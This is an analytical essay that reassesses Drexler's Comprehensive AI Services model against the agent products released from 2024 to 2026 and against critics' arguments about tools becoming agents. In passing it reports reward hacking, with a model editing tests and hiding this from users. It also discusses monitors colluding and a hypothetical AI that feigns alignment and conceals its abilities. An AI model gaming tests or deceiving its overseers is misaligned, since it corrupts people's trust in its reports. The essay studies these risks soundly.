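# How the Comprehensive AI Services Framework Has Been Reassessed Since AI Agents Became Products

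## What the services framework claimed and what its critics replied

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence could develop. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work in nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to match and then exceed human ability through a growing collection of systems, each providing a limited service. Together, he argued, these systems would be able to do anything a single all-purpose machine could, so nobody would need to build one.

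Drexler was arguing against a picture from earlier work on AI risk, above all Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that picture, a single system has goals, makes plans, acts on the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler calls this an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. Much of the fear of such a system rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation, because those means help with almost any goal. Drexler accepted this for systems whose goals have no limit of scope or time, but he disputed the assumption that powerful AI had to be like that.

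### What a service is

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program (section 3.2). The limits on a service matter more than who the client is, and a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes them explicit. It defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

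The standard example is translation (section I.7), which Drexler uses to distinguish how much a system knows from how far its goals reach, two things people tend to conflate. Translating a geology textbook or a novel well takes considerable knowledge of rocks or people, so the task can use almost any amount of intelligence. But the goal is only to translate the text, and the task ends when that is done. A translator with superhuman knowledge of psychology still gains nothing, as a translator, from acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown. Developers who reward both quality and efficiency will also tend to remove computation that does not contribute to translating.

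Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Readers usually take it as a warning that a highly intelligent machine may not have decent goals. Drexler points out in section 19 that the thesis also allows such a machine to have goals of limited scope.

To see how services could replace general intelligence, suppose a clinic needs its discharge letters in a language for which nobody has a translation system. In the older picture, a general machine would learn the language and translate the letters. In Drexler's, the clinic turns to a service that builds other services. That service uses one service to interpret the request and clarify it with the clinic, another to suggest designs, and others to build, test, monitor and upgrade the translator (section I.4 lists roughly these jobs). The finished translator only translates,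 and the systems that made it also have bounded jobs.

If the services together can do any task that anyone wants done, the collection has general ability, although no single service does. This is why Drexler uses "comprehensive" instead of "general". He writes in section 13.3 that the C in CAIS is in effect the G in AGI.

### Five claims that can fail separately

Drexler offered the model both as a forecast of AI development and as advice on keeping it safe (section 4). This makes it harder to judge, since the forecast could be wrong and the advice still good. The report also grew out of documents he shared between 2016 and 2018, and its forty sections are only loosely connected. At least five of its claims can be right or wrong independently of one another.

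**Useful AI does bounded tasks (sections 3.2, II.7 and 19.6).** Drexler argued that providing a service involves asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, checking quality and upgrading, and that each step has an end and a budget. Drexler found it hard to think of a bounded human goal that would be easier to meet another way. In such work, grabbing resources or resisting shutdown is waste, and pressure to perform well should remove it. The claim depends on what customers want as well as how AI systems behave, so what companies sell and users request is evidence for or against it.

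**Capability comes from many distinct components (sections 12.4, 15, 17.4 and 17.5).** No single service needs every competence, and engineers already build broad systems by joining narrower ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken orders has separate parts for vision, planning and speech. Drexler asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training one system "end to end", from raw input to final output with no separately designed stages, on jobs as different as conversation and driving. He thought shared components would also be more robust. For example, driving data rarely includes children chasing balls across the road, but a component also trained on people in playgrounds will have had examples of children chasing balls.

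In section 8.3 he went further and wrote that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", because developers who count costs will strip out abilities the task does not need. This looks like the claim most open to refutation of the five, because it predicts how engineers will build systems. A single model that did many unrelated jobs well at a competitive price would be direct evidence against it.

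**Unified agents add no compelling value (section 12).** Drexler was answering two common arguments that AGI agents were unavoidable. The first was that self-improving AI would become an agent more or less by itself, and the second was that such agents would be too valuable not to build. He answered the second by pointing to the service that makes services. If it can supply any capability on demand, packing all capabilities into one autonomous agent adds difficulty and danger but no new function.

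Drexler hedged this claim more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. In section 12.10 he wrote that AGI would probably arrive unless people actively prevented it, because so many want to achieve it, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. In section 6.9 he granted that people could combine services into a unitary agent, a single system that holds goals, plans and acts. In section 14.8 he identified systems that someone sets to maximise money as a particularly difficult problem. The appearance of agents therefore does not by itself refute his claim, which is about how much such agents add to what services can already do.

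**AI improves through automated research and development (sections 1 and 10).** Drexler argued that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, so advances in AI will automate them too. This gives the feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion", and Drexler thought it could run very fast. But in his version the improvement happens across a whole research enterprise, in which some systems build and test others, and no system has to rewrite itself.

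Drexler's examples in 2019 were modest: automated searches for better network designs, training algorithms and settings. They rest on a distinction between learning and competence (section 2). Each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software, even while its developers collect experience from thousands of copies and train the next version on it. A self-modifying agent that improved faster than this kind of research process would be strong evidence against the claim. Even if the claim is true, it is not very reassuring. Drexler inferred that familiar harms such as failures, abuse and economic disruption were likely to arrive sooner than people expected.

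Drexler argued that people can keep separate AI systems from colluding (section 20). One way to use a powerful system that nobody trusts is to have other powerful systems check its answers. The standard objection is that the checkers would collude with the system they are checking. Drexler replied that such collusion is fragile. It is easier when there are few actors with similar histories and objectives, when they make repeated decisions in view of one another, and when a partial conspiracy is enough. Designers can make it harder by using many systems with different knowledge and roles, and by ensuring that one defector is enough to make the collusion fail. Some components cannot collude at all, because a fixed function cannot negotiate (section 6.7).

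The argument assumes that designers control what information each system receives. It also requires the systems to be diverse. If every checker were a copy of one model, their similarity would favour collusion, according to Drexler's own list of factors.

The claims depend on one another less than the report's single label suggests. If one enormous model did every job, the claim about components would be wrong, but people could still use that model for one bounded job at a time. The non-collusion claim is less independent, because having fewer distinct models leaves fewer distinct checkers.

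### The replies of January 2019

Shah and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, both published responses in January 2019 that took the framework seriously. Neither disputed that services would come first, but they disagreed with Drexler about what would happen next.

Shah thought modular systems would arrive first because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but he expected well-integrated systems to displace them later. He based this expectation on computer vision and language processing, where researchers had recently replaced pipelines of hand-designed stages with networks that learned the whole task, and performance had jumped. Robotics seemed to be going the same way. He saw no reason for the pattern to be limited to single tasks.

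Drexler answers in sections 17.4 and 17.5 that the successes Shah had in mind were single tasks, each with one input and one measure of success, whereas general capability consists of many tasks with different inputs and measures. The distinction is reasonable, but the dispute depends on whether training on one task helps with a distant one, and in 2019 neither man had much evidence about that. Shah granted that a modular system would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but he still expected an integrated system to perform better at any given task once there was enough data and computing power.

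Shah also found it plausible that AI systems would not pursue long-term goals of their own, even if they became opaque and tightly integrated. In the discussion under his summary, he noted that the training methods of the day all produced systems that optimised over a limited stretch of time, and that nobody quite knew how to get very long-term planning out of them. So he could think Drexler wrong about architecture and possibly right about danger. People who cite the success of large general models as proof that the old fears were correct skip the question of whether such models would pursue long-term goals.

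Drexler offered the reassurance in his report that trained systems stop learning once training ends. Shah thought this did not address the worry at all, because a system with access to an external memory might do its own planning while in use, however it had been trained.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system existed. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

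Part of Ngo's case was that an open-ended agent was more likely than a set of services to reach superhuman general ability. He pointed out that humans, the only known general intelligence, are individuals with open-ended goals. He also argued that many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He did not object to modules themselves, but he thought that systems whose modules people had to specify, or even understand, would do worse than systems that learned their own internal structure.

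In the more distinctive part of his reply, Ngo accepts for the sake of argument that Drexler's services will be built and considers how people will use them. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. If enough people are removed this way, the narrow systems merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps under an instruction as unlimited as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. An overseer must also combine the services for each new task. It would need to understand the world broadly and perhaps run for very long periods, which makes it the hardest service to keep bounded. Ngo anticipated that Drexler could answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. They would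 then be back to disagreeing about whether a system divided this way can compete.

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, asked more bluntly in the comments under Shah's summary why nobody would assemble an AGI out of services, or hire services to design one, as soon as it became possible. The question matters most for section 32 of Drexler's report, which argues that the world could use advanced services to prepare defences before dangerous agents appear. That plan requires enough time between the arrival of those services and the arrival of dangerous agents. Dai found arguments in the report that services could come before agents, but little to show that agents would come much later.

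Shah suggested that connecting a service that makes plans to a service that executes them would produce a generally capable system, even though neither service has any long-term aim. Dai asked what would happen if someone told the planner to cure cancer. A planner that stops after an hour can still produce a plan that involves deceiving or killing people, so limiting its running time does not limit what the plan involves. Shah conceded that he had put the point wrongly. He said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan rather than the planner, which he felt was easier to deal with, though he could not really say why. He agreed that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone.

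Of the three exchanges, this one probably weakened the report's strategy the most and its account of how capability grows the least. In 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had already made a point related to Dai's question, arguing that economic pressure turns tools into agents.

### Two things called an agent

Much of the later dispute concerns the meaning of "agent". An *agent product* is a commercial system in which a language model uses tools in a loop, over many steps, to finish a task that a user has set. An *open-ended agent* pursues goals of its own with no set limit on scope or time. Drexler argued that open-ended agents were unnecessary. He described the other kind in the report's abstract as "a class of service-providing products", and wrote elsewhere in the report that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world. A coding agent that fixes a fault, reports back and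 stops could satisfy his definition of a service, however many steps it took.

This defence can become too easy, because if anything that eventually stops is a service, no product could count against the framework. Ngo had already complained that Drexler was replacing a fuzzy notion of AGI with a fuzzy notion of service. An agent product also lacks the limits that the job itself places on a translation system. When a general model runs in a loop, its limits come from the user's instruction and whatever caps the seller puts on time, money and access. A user could ask it to repair a spreadsheet, which is a bounded task, or tell it to keep making money, which is close to the case that worried Drexler in section 14.8.

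Whether a system is unitary is a separate question from whether it is open-ended. A single model may plan and carry out a job that ends in ten minutes, while a large organisation of separate systems may pursue a goal that never ends. Drexler's later work on "open agency" focuses on dividing planning, judging and acting among separate systems and people.

### Agent products from 2024 to 2026

The agent products arrived within about two years. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it billed as an AI software engineer. That October Anthropic began a public test of its model Claude operating a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser. In February Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which edits files and runs programs from a developer's command line, and in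 May OpenAI launched its own coding agent, Codex. In July OpenAI combined its browsing and research agents as ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's Cowork, released as a preview in January 2026, applied Claude Code's approach to documents and other office work. A month later OpenAI released a desktop application that let one person supervise several Codex agents at once.

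## The argument that useful tools become agents

Critics of the services picture had expected products like these since before Drexler wrote his report. Their argument grew out of a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested in 2012 that advanced AI would by default be a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. On his account, tools and agents can both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate these steps, so he thought they could keep the calculation and leave out the execution.

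A tool in this sense is narrower than Drexler's services, which may act as well as advise. So an argument that tools will lose to agents counts against Drexler only if the winning agents also have unbounded goals.

### Removing the person from the loop

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that agents would outperform Karnofsky's tools both at getting things done and at thinking.

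The first half of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a program takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes another hour to approve it. Removing the person would make the process twice as fast. If engineers make the program ten times faster, the process takes 66 minutes with the person and 6 without, so removing the person would make it eleven times as fast. Companies therefore gain more from removing people as the AI gets better, and Gwern thought they would remove people even where the machine was worse in other respects.

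Gwern's best example is probably "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. He reports that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes, including misclicks.

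Gwern also pointed out that people rarely want advice itself. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. He allowed that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many copies failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thought the pressure to adopt them would always remain.

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, had already made a related argument that relies on fewer assumptions. Even if someone built a safe tool, he argued, somebody else would soon build an agent, because an AI that can act without waiting for people is more effective at whatever its owner wants. Sotala and his co-author cited high-frequency trading, where decisions take fractions of a second, and weapons, where militaries were moving people from approving each action to supervising and stepping in when needed. They added that someone who is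 dying or losing a war might release a system they knew to be dangerous, since a small chance of survival is better than almost none.

Gwern argues that most buyers will prefer agents, while Sotala's version of the argument requires only one owner to give in and let a tool become an agent. Drexler accepted the weaker claim. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his 2019 report noted that he too assumed someone would eventually build a general agent.

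*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a good tool would recommend. If someone asks for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI act. The post presents this as a somewhat weak argument. I think it is weak only in that it depends on someone asking a broad question and accepting the answer.

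### Acting in order to learn

Gwern gave more weight to the second half of his argument, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that is good at choosing actions can use that skill on itself, by choosing which data to study, how long to work on a problem, which outside resources to consult and which experiment to run next.

A toy problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose a program has to find the dose above which a substance becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone else picks the doses at random, the program needs on the order of 1/ε examples to locate the threshold to within ε. If it can pick the doses itself, it can test the midpoint, discard half the scale and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) tests. For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten tests instead of a thousand. Real problems are rarely this simple, and the gains Gwern cites from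 ordinary experimental design are closer to 50 per cent.

He also argues that some knowledge is almost impossible to get from a fixed dataset. Random movements of a robot arm will hardly ever include a successful grip, so a system that only studies recordings of them has almost no successes to learn from. Expert data can instead lack examples of bad play, so Go programs that learned only from human games could respond badly to certain hopeless strategies that no competent player had tried. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by predicting human moves, which took it to professional level, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely in future.

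Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only answer questions. He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. He also grants that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

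The larger problem is that Gwern defines actions too broadly. His list includes automated searches for better training settings and attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than others. By that standard Drexler's translator is already an agent, since modern translation systems rely on attention. But choosing how much weight to give each word in a sentence is very different from pursuing a goal in the world. Even if Gwern is right that making such choices improves learning, that would tell us little about whether the resulting systems have goals that outlast their tasks.

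*AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum post that accepts Gwern's argument, adds that systems solve hard problems better when they can set their own subgoals, because they can then work backwards from the result and divide the problem up. One possible subgoal is to stop people from interfering. This leads more directly to the old fears than anything in Gwern's list, although a job as limited as the translator's would seldom require such a subgoal.

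### The score in 2023

For a while the evidence went against both camps. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 was released, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the predictions had held up after eleven years, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*

JP Addison answered that both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems were useful for many more things than the tool camp had expected, but they were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he would have expected such general ability to require agency. He was tempted to call the debate a draw. But after rereading Karnofsky, he thought the narrower claim that AI need not be an agent had described the world of 2023 rather well, though he still expected agents to come.

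Oliver Habryka objected that the models were predicting people, who are quite agentic, and that many users had seen Microsoft's chatbot Sydney try to talk them out of shutting it down. Addison replied that he was judging the models against their other abilities. A system that could pass a law school admission test should not need coaxing to take simple initiative, yet evaluators had needed to coax GPT-4.

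Addison's verdict was reasonable at the time, and it counted more against Gwern's claim about intelligence than against his claim about economics. The most capable systems had acquired most of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text that they had no part in choosing. A commenter under *AGI isn't just a technology* complained that alignment theorists had never predicted this gap between intelligence and agency. The post's author answered that the argument implies only that developers will add agency to whatever improvements they find, however they find them. That reply is a fair defence of the economic claim, but it gives up much of the claim that tools would also fall behind in intelligence.

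### What changed in late 2024

Addison's premise held for about eighteen months. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models showed that reinforcement learning could greatly improve language models' reasoning, and then their tool use.

The method starts with a model already trained to predict text. Developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning at length, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that ended in correct answers more likely. For tool use, developers put the model in an environment with a tool such as a browser or a command line and reward it based on the final state of the task. The model has to take an action, read the result and decide what to do next, the same skill that evaluators had to work to elicit from GPT-4.

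Earlier attempts to get this behaviour from prompts alone had mostly disappointed. People had connected language models to command lines as early as 2020, but the models lost track of what they were doing or repeated their mistakes. Training models on whole sequences of actions made long tasks practical enough for commercial products.

It also revived the second half of Gwern's argument. In a January 2025 remark reposted by the programmer Willison (2025), Gwern said that much of the point of a model like o1 was to generate training data for its successor. When o1 reaches a right answer after several dead ends, developers can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the cleaned-up version. This resembles AlphaGo's self-play, in which the useful data also came from the system's own attempts.

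But people still choose most of what these models practise. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a website or making a financial model in Excel. The essay argues that this is puzzling if human-like learners are close, because they could learn on the job and would not need skills built in beforehand. Gwern had imagined an agent that decides for itself what it needs to learn, but the models of 2025 chose only their actions within exercises, and developers set both the exercises and the rewards.

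### Is agency a thin layer?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had offered a different reply to Gwern before reasoning models appeared. He argued that training a very large model to predict static data is the most effective known way to turn computing power into intelligence. He called the result an "intelligence forklift", on which developers had spent 99.9 per cent of the computation, with a light adapter on top that turned it into a chatbot. He accepted that people would build useful agents, and he did not argue that a person must always be in the loop, but he expected most of the intelligence to come from a large static predictor.

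His figure referred to GPT-3.5. Outsiders cannot estimate the current figure with much confidence, because the leading developers keep most details of their training private. The growth of an industry devoted to building training environments suggests that the adapter has grown considerably.

Evidence about what the later training adds is mixed. In a comment under the 2025 essay *Teaching AI to reason*, its author agrees that reinforcement learning opens up capabilities that predicting internet text cannot provide. But researchers have since found that s1, a dataset of about a thousand worked examples of long reasoning, can bring out much the same behaviour in a model, so much of the ability was presumably there already. It can also be argued that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models think for longer, with a smaller improvement at any fixed length.

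Barak therefore still looks right that prediction supplies the foundation. No company has produced a comparable general agent by reinforcement learning from scratch, as one would expect from Gwern's own remark about how badly that method learns complex things. But Barak's treatment of the rest as a light attachment now looks wrong, because reinforcement learning improves models' mathematics and programming, which are clearly part of the main work Barak credited to prediction.

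Even if agency is only a thin layer, that would not be very reassuring. If agency takes little effort to add to a capable predictor, anyone with access to the predictor can add it, which strengthens Sotala's argument. A training stage's share of computation also does not measure how much the stage affects behaviour. A brief final stage could determine what a model does with everything it learned earlier.

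### Who says the critics were right

Some people have said explicitly that events proved the critics right, although the clearest statements predate the agent products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development and has since scored Drexler's 2019 report, wrote in West's thread that the default path was leading to "pretty much exactly the sorts of agentic AGI" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worried about eleven years earlier.

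He also said he would count himself very wrong if five years later, in April 2028, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without people and could not learn while in use, and no coordinated slowdown explained this. The products described earlier already take long series of actions, so that outcome has been ruled out. However, his test was about autonomy and would have come out the same way whether or not the systems had goals of their own.

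The reply to the sceptical commenter under *AGI isn't just a technology* was blunter. It listed ways developers had been connecting language models to the internet, code and other programs, and concluded, "Exactly as predicted." Its most recent example was OpenAI's plug-ins, so it too was about the forerunners of the current products. The reply has held up very well as a claim about competitive pressure.

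In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that companies are making AI agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. They do not claim that this proves them right, though a reader could easily infer it, since the page describes the same incentive that Gwern and Sotala had described.

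The page also makes the stronger claim that AI systems tend to become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. When the model could not solve a programming problem properly, it sometimes wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected, or changed the tests, although neither users nor Anthropic wanted it to. Users reported that it sometimes hid this from them.

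This is evidence against the version of the services view in which a system does its bounded job and nothing else. Rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them. But the cheating served the assigned task and stopped when the task ended. It shows that developers do not fully control how an agent pursues its goal, which is a different problem from an agent acquiring a larger goal.

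### What does not follow

It is now hard to dispute that developers built agents and that users wanted them. Showing that this leads to open-ended goals requires separate evidence because, as the blog Bayesian Investor explains, Gwern's examples concern whether a person approves each action, while Drexler worried about how far a system's goals reach.

A trading firm wants a program that acts without waiting for a person. It could tell the program to maximise returns over many years, but it could also finish all the learning and fix the strategy before switching the program on, or build a program that optimises only the next number it outputs. The blog's author expects these safer designs to work about as well in most cases. If the firm wants a better program next year, a separate process can improve it. The argument rests on plausibility, and nobody appears to have tested the designs against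 each other, but it does show that a program can be fast and autonomous without optimising over a long horizon.

Today's coding agents look much the same. An agent speeding up a piece of software will normally work out which operations to combine and write tests to confirm that the output has not changed. It is very unlikely to check whether the software will help train a rival AI and sabotage the software if so.

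In August 2024, Gwern Branwen, the best-known advocate of the view that tools become agents, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that automation would start with workers rather than chief executives (*Dwarkesh Patel Interview*). He thought that if people kept an advantage anywhere, it should be in long-term vision, because AI would be "too myopic" to carry out a novel strategy over a long period. He was thus describing agents with rather short horizons, arranged in a pyramid, with a human executive choosing among their proposals.

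None of this guarantees that the horizons stay short. Some users already tell agents to go and make a lot of money. Ordinary delegation can also lengthen them over time, which *Bayesian Investor* illustrates with an imaginary pizza company. When the company has a few hundred employees, the owner can make every policy decision. With thousands, the owner has to give people broader aims, such as balancing taste against health, but can still cap what they spend on long-term development. An owner who wants a still larger empire stops managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that promise the most future profit. This removes the limits Drexler wanted, even though nobody intended to remove them.

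Because of this argument, the blog's author doubted that services under human control would stay competitive. He guessed that, if the leading developers were reasonably responsible, human-level services would arrive between a few months and a decade before general systems with broad goals.

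## How the 2019 forecasts compare with what was built

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, published a revision of the model in Drexler's report. He still agreed with much of the report, perhaps even its core, but he thought it had failed to anticipate foundation models and that they changed the implications of the rest.

### One model under many services

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to describe something different, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended it. In his reading, companies train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as the task requires. They start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, so automation spreads slowly through the economy. Eventually it reaches AI research, which speeds everything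 up.

Training a new model from scratch for each task might have made sense in 2018, when budgets were tiny. It is very wasteful when adequate performance takes roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and much of what a model learns for one task would help with the next.

Barnett illustrated this with invented prices. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each additional one costs only $1 billion, so all ten cost $1.009 trillion. Companies would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett called this a single "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what the economist Robin Hanson had predicted.

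Barnett's prices probably make adaptation look too easy. As the previous section described, whole companies now build exercises to teach models particular skills, which they would have little reason to do if a general model could learn any job for almost no money. But those exercises add to a model that already exists, so Barnett was right that most developers would start from an existing general model.

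He expected models to keep becoming more general gradually, as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He guessed that going from "barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks" to general enough for nearly everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training computation. If the increase needed was near the lower end, he expected a fast takeoff, though not the older scenario of one machine rapidly rewriting itself.

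Foundation models also concentrate the industry. Barnett expected only a few firms to supply the best ones because they are so expensive to train, and he thought a firm using a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. Services built on the same model would share its faults, so a single fault could spread through the economy. He thought the ease of controlling a few developers might roughly offset this risk.

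Barnett argued that companies would still have a reason to specialise, because large general models cost more to run. A company that wants translations could adapt a general model and then compress it until it does little else, whereas a model doing a chief executive's job might need to stay as general as possible. This preserves part of Drexler's economic argument, but the savings come from running models rather than training them.

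Drexler's forecast of specialized systems has so far held only in part. He expected developers to remove unrelated abilities from a translation system. Developers do sell smaller and cheaper models, but most of these are less capable general-purpose models that can both translate and write code, because developers have usually found it cheaper to leave the extra abilities in.

Some readers of Barnett's post thought he had given up on specialised models too soon. One called GPT broad but shallow and expected people to develop many separate tools for different fields. Another knew people who avoided ChatGPT because its training data stopped in 2021, and thought such problems would delay general models in overtaking newly trained specialist ones. The second objection mostly stopped applying once developers gave the models web search. The first still applies in some fields, since researchers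 use separately trained models for tasks such as predicting protein shapes, but it does not describe coding or office work, where most agent products compete.

### Two defences of the report

One commenter thought that readers were confusing narrow goals with narrow knowledge. Drexler's report separates the two in its translation example. Section 21 adds that translation systems at the time already learned from open-ended collections of text and developed representations of meaning that were not specific to any one language. The report also allows for specialised modules trained on diverse, overlapping subjects.

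This answers anyone who thinks the existence of knowledgeable models refutes the framework. It does not answer Barnett, who replied that he had never attributed that view to Drexler, and that his point was about sharing the cost of automation across tasks. Drexler had come close to this too. In section 16 he argued that pooling the experience of many copies speeds up learning and spreads its cost, with self-driving cars as his example. A fleet of cars shares the cost of learning to drive, but a foundation model shares costs between driving, translation and bookkeeping, and that step is missing from the picture Barnett describes. (Drexler has since given his own account of what he missed.)

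The other defence is that the framework never ruled out a few firms controlling most of the services. A commenter remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services inside one floor of DeepMind's building. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the report, which argues for separate roles and does not require separate owners. Barnett agreed that the framework had always been compatible with control by a few firms. He called foundation models an update to the framework rather than a contradiction of it, because he thought they made that outcome nearly certain.

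But if the framework fits both an economy full of independent suppliers and a small group within one company, as this defence implies, neither outcome is evidence for it.

A third commenter thought Barnett had understated the damage. This commenter read the framework as relying on two conditions. The first was that people in each part of the economy would supervise their AI systems and relax that supervision only as they came to trust the engineered parts. The second was that the existing economy would stay slightly ahead of the best general AI, leaving few unclaimed opportunities for a rogue system and little reason for investors to fund general AI. The commenter thought foundation models probably wreck both conditions. The second has clearly fared badly, because general models turned out to be a good way of supplying services, which gave investors a reason to fund them.

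The same commenter asked who would decide what foundation models are used for. It could be the AI itself, which would mean an AI running the economy. It could be the developer, but a company would struggle to make products for ten thousand uses unless its AI did most of the work. Or it could be everyone else, building on models rented from the developer, which was OpenAI's approach in 2023. The worry with this last option was that customers would make the models act on their own, as some were already trying to do with GPT-4.

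Agent products have since made the developer's position much easier than the commenter expected. A company can sell one agent and let customers describe their own tasks, instead of building a separate product for each use. The customer still decides what the model is for, which is close to what Drexler described.

### The exchange between Kokotajlo and Barnett

Barnett had credited Drexler with two good predictions, that AI would still rely on deep learning and that there would be millions of AIs "rather than just one huge system that acts as a unified entity". Daniel Kokotajlo objected to both. He asked who had supposedly expected deep learning to be gone by 2023, and argued that the field was moving towards a single huge system.

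He preferred a forecast Eliezer Yudkowsky made in a 2017 Facebook comment, two years before Drexler's report. In Yudkowsky's story, a company tries to train a research AI to obey orders safely. The system is too opaque for anyone to read its preferences, and it appears to become well behaved around the time it learns what its supervisors want to hear. It later hides some of its abilities, while its makers hesitate to slow down because rival countries have stolen the code.

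Barnett agreed with Yudkowsky about opacity, saying Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent a system of services would be. He found the rest of Yudkowsky's story unrealistic as of 2023. He had seen no significant evidence of "a little agent inside plotting" during real training, and he expected training to select strongly for impressive performance, so models would be unlikely to naturally hide what they could do. Kokotajlo conceded that this last point could go either way. He put more weight on the story's setting, which is mostly inside one laboratory. He said the world might look more like Drexler's if AI took off in 2035, but that a takeoff in 2026 would happen at one of the big labs.

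They then argued about what "unified" meant. Barnett asked why GPT-4, which was certainly more general than its predecessors, should also count as more unified. He expected that if a future GPT took over the world, it would do so as a coalition of millions of copies.

Kokotajlo answered that the similarity of the copies mattered more than their number, since Yudkowsky had always expected a dangerous AI to copy itself. Copies of ChatGPT ran the same model and had the same memories, he said, because an upgrade reached all of them together, and they had nearly the same values, allowing for differences in their prompts. He said people call a system non-monolithic when they expect factions and power struggles inside it, and he thought a single human probably had more of those than ChatGPT. In his view, the field could have developed as Drexler described, with parts that people could combine like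 products in an economy, but it had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models".

Barnett agreed that identical copies were a significant point against Drexler's model and that GPT-4 was not very modular. But he said GPT-4 was "just a bounded service", as Drexler had described, and did not plot or coordinate with other instances of itself to pursue long-term goals. He also thought specialisation might return, because people still divide their work into separate jobs even though human assistants can be very general.

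Kokotajlo then accused Barnett of retreating to an easier claim. Barnett was asking whether the copies were acting together, as neurons in a brain do, while Kokotajlo wanted to know whether they *would* act as one if they ever pursued a goal of their own. Kokotajlo could therefore grant that GPT-4 was not plotting and still call it unified. Both could be right about GPT-4, which is partly why neither persuaded the other.

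Kokotajlo proposed that they make bets or forecasts and reassess in two years. Barnett agreed that concrete forecasts might be worth making.

### The same criteria in late 2026

The two years ended in 2025, but the comparison is more informative now because of the agent products. The criteria below come from the exchange, and the last column gives an assessment of each based on the products and events of 2026.

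| Criterion | Verdict in 2023 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies share values | Kokotajlo: yes, apart from prompts. Barnett: prompts matter. | Mostly yes. Copies share their training, but prompts still change what they do. |
| Copies share memories | Both: yes. | Partly. Copies share what they learned in training, but products also keep separate records for users and projects. |
| No factions among copies | Kokotajlo: none, and none likely. Barnett: no evidence yet. | Unsettled. Large groups of agents have coordinated, but not all of them joined in. |
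| No modularity | Both: GPT-4 is not very modular. Barnett: it could return. | Models remain general. Modularity has returned mainly in the roles that products give them. |
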